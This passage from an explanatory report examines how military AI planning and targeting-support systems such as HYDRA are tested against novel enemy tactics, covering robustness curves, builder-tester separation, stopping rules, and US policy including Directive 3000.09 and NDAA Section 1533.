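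HYDRA was also worse at ordinary missions. In the missile tests, before anything had changed, it destroyed the target in 78 per cent of missions, compared with 100 per cent for the ordinary planner, and its false-positive rate was 22 per cent. Chao and colleagues explain that they had not yet fully developed HYDRA's model of the detailed simulator, where much more happens by chance. In the simpler simulator, HYDRA raised no false alarms and destroyed the target every time after the missiles' range grew, though aircraft survival was 50 per cent. The fall in target destruction from 100 per cent in the simpler simulator to 9 per cent in the detailed one suggests that results from either are a poor guide to a real battlefield.

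The researchers chose by hand five things HYDRA could revise, because checking every variable would have taken too long: weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, enemy missile range and how much damage an enemy unit can take. None of these describes a new enemy fighter or a changed patrol route. When the testers introduced those, HYDRA often increased its estimate of the missiles' range, since a longer range also explained the lost aircraft. HYDRA's new route happened to avoid the fighters as well, so it worked even though the explanation was wrong.

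It might stop working as soon as the fighters moved. A staff given this explanation by a decision-support system would also look for a new missile, and might warn other units away from launchers that had not changed. HYDRA therefore made the same kind of mistake as a closed-set classifier, even though it had correctly detected that something was new.

HYDRA also learns only after a battle, so the enemy usually succeeds once before HYDRA adapts. People may need less experience than that. In *NovPhy*, a test set based on a game like Angry Birds, human players correctly detected the new element in almost all trials, usually in the first level where it appeared. The agents in these experiments all predate today's best language models, so their results are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

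### Robustness curves

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) recommends that Pentagon evaluators plot a curve of a system's error against the distance between the test data and the training data, instead of relying on a single result from one novelty at one strength. A robust system gets worse gradually as the distance grows, even if it makes slightly more errors on familiar data. The curves in the report are illustrative and do not show measured results.

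For images, the distance can be as simple as the angle by which the testers rotate a picture. For whole sets of situations, Brown and colleagues suggest measures such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of situation *i* in the test and *q*ᵢ is its share in training. Such a curve might look like the one for the earlier example, in which a force can guard the north, split or keep a central reserve. In training, 90 per cent of attacks came from the north and 10 per cent from the south. The last three columns give the average loss for each deployment.

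| Attacks in the test | Distance *D* | Guard the north | Split the force | Central reserve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% north, 10% south | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 |
| 70% north, 30% south | 0.15 | 2.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 50% north, 50% south | 0.51 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| All from the south | 2.30 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| All from the sea | Infinite | 12 | 12 | 5 |

Guarding the north looks best at distance zero, but its losses rise quickly. For a commander who could accept an average loss of 3, the curve shows that this plan becomes unacceptable once more than 37.5 per cent of attacks come from the south. An ordinary accuracy test would not show this because it uses only the first row.

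The method breaks down in the last row. No attack in training came from the sea, so *q* is zero and the distance is infinite. A parachute landing missing from training would also be infinitely far away, so the formula could not rank the two. Brown and colleagues allow experts to design their own distance measure, but then someone has to decide how different a sea landing is from a land attack.

They also recommend testing the system with both random changes and the changes most likely to make it fail. The second test seems more important for enemy behaviour, since an enemy that finds the steep part of the curve has good reason to stay there.

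### What if nobody imagined it?

Somebody has to program each novelty into the simulator, so a test can contain only what its designers have imagined. Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet. An agent could therefore pass at all eight levels and still fail against a real enemy who uses a strategy the designers didn't imagine.

SAIL-ON hid the novelties from the people who built the agents. Ten teams designed agents and six others designed tests, with a firewall between them. In earlier research the same people had often done both, so the novelties were not really new to the developers. A tactic that the testers know well can still be useful in a test if neither the system nor its developers have prepared for it. However, the secrecy makes the results hard for outside reviewers to verify. The testers also need a steady supply of new material,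 since a developer who has seen a test can prepare for it next time.

The separation looks weaker in the HYDRA experiment. Four of the HYDRA paper's seven authors had also worked on the paper by Chadwick and colleagues that proposed the military novelties. HYDRA's five adjustable assumptions included missile range, damage, protected sites and weather, and the tests changed all four. HYDRA misread only the changes that matched none of its five assumptions.

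Human red teams free to choose their own moves can go beyond a prepared list, as the Marines did when they hid under a cardboard box. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls for very close links between red teams and the Air Force's testers, although it mainly covers attacks on the software and its data. A red team working inside a simulator can make only the moves the simulator allows, so it helps to run some tests in the field. The team may also share the designers' beliefs. In Go, defences that stopped known attackers often failed against new ones, so a red team needs to test the system again after every repair.

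Testers can also measure how a system fails, as well as how often. Scenario Zero's agent lost its first jet because it had no information about the longer range, which was perhaps unavoidable. It lost the others because it had no rule for stopping. If 95 per cent of aircraft normally returned and losses were independent, the chance of losing three given aircraft in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A system could halt at that point and call for a person without identifying why the aircraft were disappearing.

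This seems the best of the three replies, because a stopping rule that works for a longer missile range would probably also work for a cause nobody had imagined. But the rule takes effect only after three aircraft are lost, and an enemy that discovered it could stop the raids by shooting down three more. It also needs repeated missions with quick results, so it would not help against a single large attack.

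### What US rules require

The Pentagon already requires some of this for autonomous weapons. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, they must work as intended in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The directive also instructs the Pentagon's operational test office to check their performance under conditions "including potential adversary action", as quoted by the National Academies.

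Because the directive does not cover decision-support systems, it does not require anyone to test target-recommendation software against an adaptive enemy, even if officers approve nearly everything the software recommends. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline fell in September, so the 2023 directive may no longer be current.

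Targeting software may also move from advising to acting. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If targeting software began to initiate strikes, it would presumably come under the directive and have to pass tests from which software that only recommends strikes can be exempt.

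Congress took a broader approach in Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025 and creates a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting up the team and June 2027 for a department-wide framework. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* adds that the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and that the team ends by 2030.

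None of those four headings specifically covers unfamiliar enemy behaviour, though the testing procedures could include it. The timetable is slow compared with the spread of the software. Maven had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, nine months before the framework is due.

The choice of leader is also awkward because the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who leads the team, announced a new network of AI agents for battle management and targeting in June 2026. An office that promotes the software may find it harder to design a test that the software is likely to fail. Brown and colleagues want a knowledgeable and independent evaluator, and SAIL-ON put a firewall between builders and testers.

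Other countries' rules leave similar gaps. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing systems within well-defined uses throughout their lives. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is legal, but a system can be legal and still fail against a new tactic.

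### Proposals for decision-support systems

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support. They want a named person to be accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, records of the system's reasoning, and mandatory legal reviews. They also propose more testing before the section 1533 framework is ready, including stress tests in realistic simulated "military ranges". The stress tests would mainly look for systems that depart from their operators' intentions, but testers could introduce new enemy tactics in the same simulations.

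Reviewing every target is manageable even at the speed of recent wars. US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 342 a day. Spending an hour on each would take 43 officers working eight-hour shifts, and more in practice, because the software also proposes targets that nobody strikes. The review would help against a new strategy only if the officers had evidence that the same software had not already sorted.

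Probasco and colleagues recommend steps that commanders can take without a new law, such as regular certification of units. According to the summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the recommendations, units should also be ready to change a system's settings as conditions change, and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Each certification could include an unannounced change in enemy behaviour, to test the operators as well as the software.

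Congress may take up part of this. A House subcommittee's draft for the 2027 defence act, published by the House Armed Services Committee, includes a reporting programme for AI incidents and a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models.

### The case for fielding faster

Testing takes time, but Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that the Pentagon must field AI faster than it has in the past to remain competitive. Several of them work in the office that now leads the section 1533 team. They blame much of the delay on uncertainty about what developers have to prove, and propose that developers state explicit claims about a system and give evidence for each. Clear requirements could speed up approval without lowering the standard.

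Updating a system quickly can also help defend against new strategies. When recognisers failed in Ukraine, Maven's staff had companies retrain theirs overnight. If every update needed six months of testing, the failures would have continued for six months, and an enemy that changes tactics every few weeks would always be ahead. Kapusta and colleagues want testing to continue after fielding, with new checks at regular intervals or when something changes, which suits this problem better than one long test at the start.

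They accept that testers may be unable to cover all foreseeable conditions. Their main claim for any system is that it will achieve its intended results without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". A novel strategy can take a system outside that scope without anyone noticing, and the claim would then no longer apply to the battle the commander was fighting. Someone has to notice the change before a new check can begin, and the National Academies warn that AI models cannot reliably detect when data differ from their training data.

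Fast updates to a model therefore work best when its first failure is visible and small enough to survive. A recogniser that misses damaged tanks meets both conditions, because analysts can see the tanks in the images and correct the labels. When a warning system misses an invasion, the failure may be neither visible nor survivable, and the attack will have succeeded by the time developers have the data to retrain the system.
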